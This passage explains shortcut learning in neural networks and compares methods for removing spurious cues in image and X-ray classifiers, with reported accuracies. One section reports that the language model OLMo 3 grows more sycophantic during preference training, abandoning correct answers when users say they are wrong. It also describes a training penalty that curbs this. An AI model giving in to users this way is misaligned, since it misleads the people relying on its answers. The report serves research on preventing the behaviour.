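### A comparison on scarce data

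In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared all of these methods except simple changes to the data. They used five sets of images:

- **Squares:** the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** the task is to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the cue is how bold an added watermark is.
- **Blond:** the task is to recognise blond hair, and the cue is gender.
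- **Camelyon17:** the task is to detect breast cancer in tissue, and the cue is a colour difference between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** the task is to tell growing ovarian follicles from dormant ones by their layers of cells, and the cue is size.

They sampled the first four sets to create a very strong bias. In the symmetric versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of images. In the asymmetric versions, half of one class had the cue, but only 2% of the other class did. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images, so a rare group had eight images for training and two for validation. The follicle set, with 1,507 images, kept its natural bias, in which size alone gives the right answer for 82% of images.

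For each dataset, all methods started from the same ordinarily trained network. The table shows the percentage accuracy averaged over the four groups. Methods that need cue labels received the true ones.

| Dataset | Before | Counterfactual distillation | Reliance penalty | Projection | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
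| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
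| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

Counterfactual distillation, the reliance penalty and projection build on techniques for explaining networks, and they generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. Counterfactual distillation was the most consistent, with the best result on six of the nine datasets and the second best on two. It failed on the asymmetric hospital images, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the generated images but could not work out why.

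The comparison may make counterfactual distillation look better than it is. Bender helped develop the method, and its teacher was a model trained on balanced data. A hospital with only biased data would have to get the information that model supplied from an expert. Bender and colleagues reported a test with a human teacher only on the squares, where the person's corrections helped, but less than the model's.

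DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images to keep the data the same for every method. On most of the datasets, its balanced sample had only 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly, so DFR had little error to learn from. On the follicles, the sample had 372 images, the network got 18% of them wrong, and DFR came second. DFR's results on the symmetric hospital images also differed between two papers by the same team. It raised accuracy from 55.3% to 71.9% in the 2025 paper but only to 63.2% in the 2026 one.

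### Choosing settings with two images

Most of these methods have settings, such as which layer to edit or how large to make λ. Builders normally keep the settings that do best on the validation data, but with only two images from a rare group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The symmetric datasets have four rare validation images. If someone tries 100 settings, each with a 50% chance of getting any rare image right, about six will get all four right by luck.

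This caused mistakes. On the asymmetric hair data, projection worked best at the sixth layer but scored highest on the validation images at the first. On the follicles, the chosen version of projection scored 76.6% on the test set, while one that calculated the cue's direction differently would have scored 81.1%. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had fewer settings to choose from. Counterfactual distillation avoids the problem by using the share of edited pictures whose answer has changed according to the teacher.

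When Delzer and Bender replaced the true cue labels with labels from SpRAy, they got usable ones for only five of the nine datasets, even after a lot of manual work. In the symmetric smiling data, SpRAy assigned 30 serious faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. With these labels, the reliance penalty reached 57.0% instead of 68.7%. A repair based on poor labels can also be worse than no repair. On the follicles, the penalty fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

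### Shortcuts across the layers

DFR works only if the fault lies mostly in the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested where the fault lies. They trained pairs of networks side by side with some layers shared, one on clean pictures and the other on pictures with a misleading cue. They divided four types of network into six blocks each and used three cues: a digit in the corner of the picture, the background behind a bird, and gender in photographs labelled by hair colour.

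No single block accounted for all of the extra errors. The earlier blocks mostly learned the cue, while the later ones mostly lost features that would have worked on clean pictures. In networks already trained on ImageNet, the last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of this forgetting when the cue was very common. By the researchers' definition, training only the last layer on clean data would have avoided that share of the extra errors. DFR therefore has a sound basis when clean data are plentiful, and its weak results with 32 images are probably due more to the small sample than to the method.

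The network also made almost no extra errors on the digits and birds when its earlier layers learned from clean pictures and only the last layer learned from misleading ones. The best place to intervene depended on the dataset and the type of network, so Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that one general method exists. Delzer and Bender similarly found that projection worked best at the fourth layer on one version of the hair data and at the sixth on the other.

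Kauffmann and colleagues edited CLIP, the network that matched garbage trucks by a text logo, by removing the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text. (A feature map records where in the picture one feature appears.) When every picture had a logo, the edit raised the truck classifier's accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%, the same as the unedited network's accuracy on the original pictures. The edited network scored 85.2% on those original pictures. An edit like this carries over to every classifier later built on the network, so they don't each have to be repaired. But a product that has to read road signs needs the removed features, and the researchers report no test of such a task.

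Blurring the pictures slightly before processing repaired the factory defect detectors. After the switch to smoother resizing, the blur raised the simple detector's F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93 and PatchCore's from 0.85 to 0.96. It also improved both detectors' results on the original pictures, although blurring could in principle hide a fine scratch.

### When the cue always matches the label

In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested reliance penalties on data with no counterexamples (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). They first used 2,066 pictures of birds, with land birds always on land and water birds always on water. After ordinary training on these pictures, the image network DINOv2 had a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalties on its final internal representation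 raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how the researchers measured reliance.

The penalty required information that was not in the training set. The researchers showed the network 64 other birds, each on both backgrounds, and used the average difference in internal activity as the background direction. They did not need to know the birds' species, but they had to know that the background was the problem. A direction that detects the background well can still be less effective for removing its influence. In a version with most of the network frozen, the average difference gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while the direction that a simple classifier used to detect the background gave about 80%.

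The second experiment used the chest-drain shortcut that Oakden-Rayner's team described in 2020. Fel and colleagues assembled 1,152 chest X-rays, half showing both a collapsed lung and a drain and half showing neither. They trained a simple classifier on the output of RAD-DINO, an existing network for X-rays. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, against 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. Penalties based on drain labels closed most of the gap.

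The researchers then tried to find the cue without naming it. They trained a sparse autoencoder on RAD-DINO's activity and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored how likely each feature was to be an irrelevant cue, based on what the feature highlighted. It picked out drains, as well as electrode leads, printed text and the edges of the image. In several cases, penalties based on these features worked as well as or better than balanced training.

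This is one of the few experiments that go from inspection to repair with little human help, but it still relied on drain labels. The researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays used to calculate the directions, and to choose the settings. The instructions also told the language model to look for medical equipment. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. And 56% is only slightly better than guessing, so a classifier that matches it has lost most of its dependence on drains but still can't reliably find collapsed lungs.

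The third experiment studies a rule that nobody planted. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during preference training, in which it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. To measure this, researchers ask it factual multiple-choice questions, tell it that its answers are wrong, and count how often it gives in. The cause is hard to find in the data. A language model that judged the replies found sycophancy in less than 1% of the examples, and more often in the rejected replies than in the preferred ones.

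The likely explanation is that most of the preferred replies came from a large model and most of the rejected ones from a small model. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one, and OLMo may learn that difference even from replies that show no sycophancy. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs helped only slightly. Fel and colleagues instead penalised the preference for the preferred reply whenever it depended on an internal direction for sycophancy. With the most successful penalty, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level while the model kept nearly all of its gains on six standard benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, but several other forms of the penalty failed. Although this rule was found by testing behaviour, the experiment is good evidence that builders can block a rule even when they cannot find its source in the data.

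Fel and colleagues also found that training against an internal measure can make that measure less informative.

### New shortcuts and lower scores

A network that can no longer use one shortcut may rely more on another. Li and colleagues showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), using pictures of cars in which both the background and a second object were misleading clues to the type of car. Several methods that made networks rely less on one clue made them rely more on the other.

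For example, suppose the background and the object each match the label in 95% of the pictures. If builders rebalance the data so that the background no longer predicts the label, a rule based on the background is right half the time, but a rule based on the object is still right 95% of the time, so training now favours the object. Caruana's warning about deleting the asthma column has the same basis.

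The effect could easily have gone unnoticed in the April 2026 comparison, because Delzer and Bender measured only one cue per dataset, and some of their data contained others. A few hospital images, all in the healthy class, had a black bar across part of the picture, and SpRAy grouped images by this bar instead of by hospital colour. In the hair data, it often grouped faces by background colour. A repair aimed at gender might have made the network rely more on the background without lowering any of the reported scores. Counterfactual distillation can in principle correct several cues at once, because the generator can change different features of the same picture, but Delzer and Bender leave open how several cues would affect any of the methods.

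A successful repair can also look like a failure on the original test set, where the shortcut still gives the right answer. On the symmetric squares, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3% and average group accuracy to 61.3%. The two common groups, which make up 98% of the biased data, therefore averaged at most 72.3%. The repaired network would score no more than about 72% on a test set with the same bias, while the original network scored 97.5% on the validation images. Tsoy and Konstantinov similarly found that networks whose earlier layers had learned from clean pictures made more errors when the cue matched every label.

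The accuracy lost by removing a rule depends on the method as well as on the cue. Projection and the reliance penalty improved accuracy on the rare groups of squares without reducing it on the common ones, and the CLIP edit did not lower accuracy on the original truck pictures.
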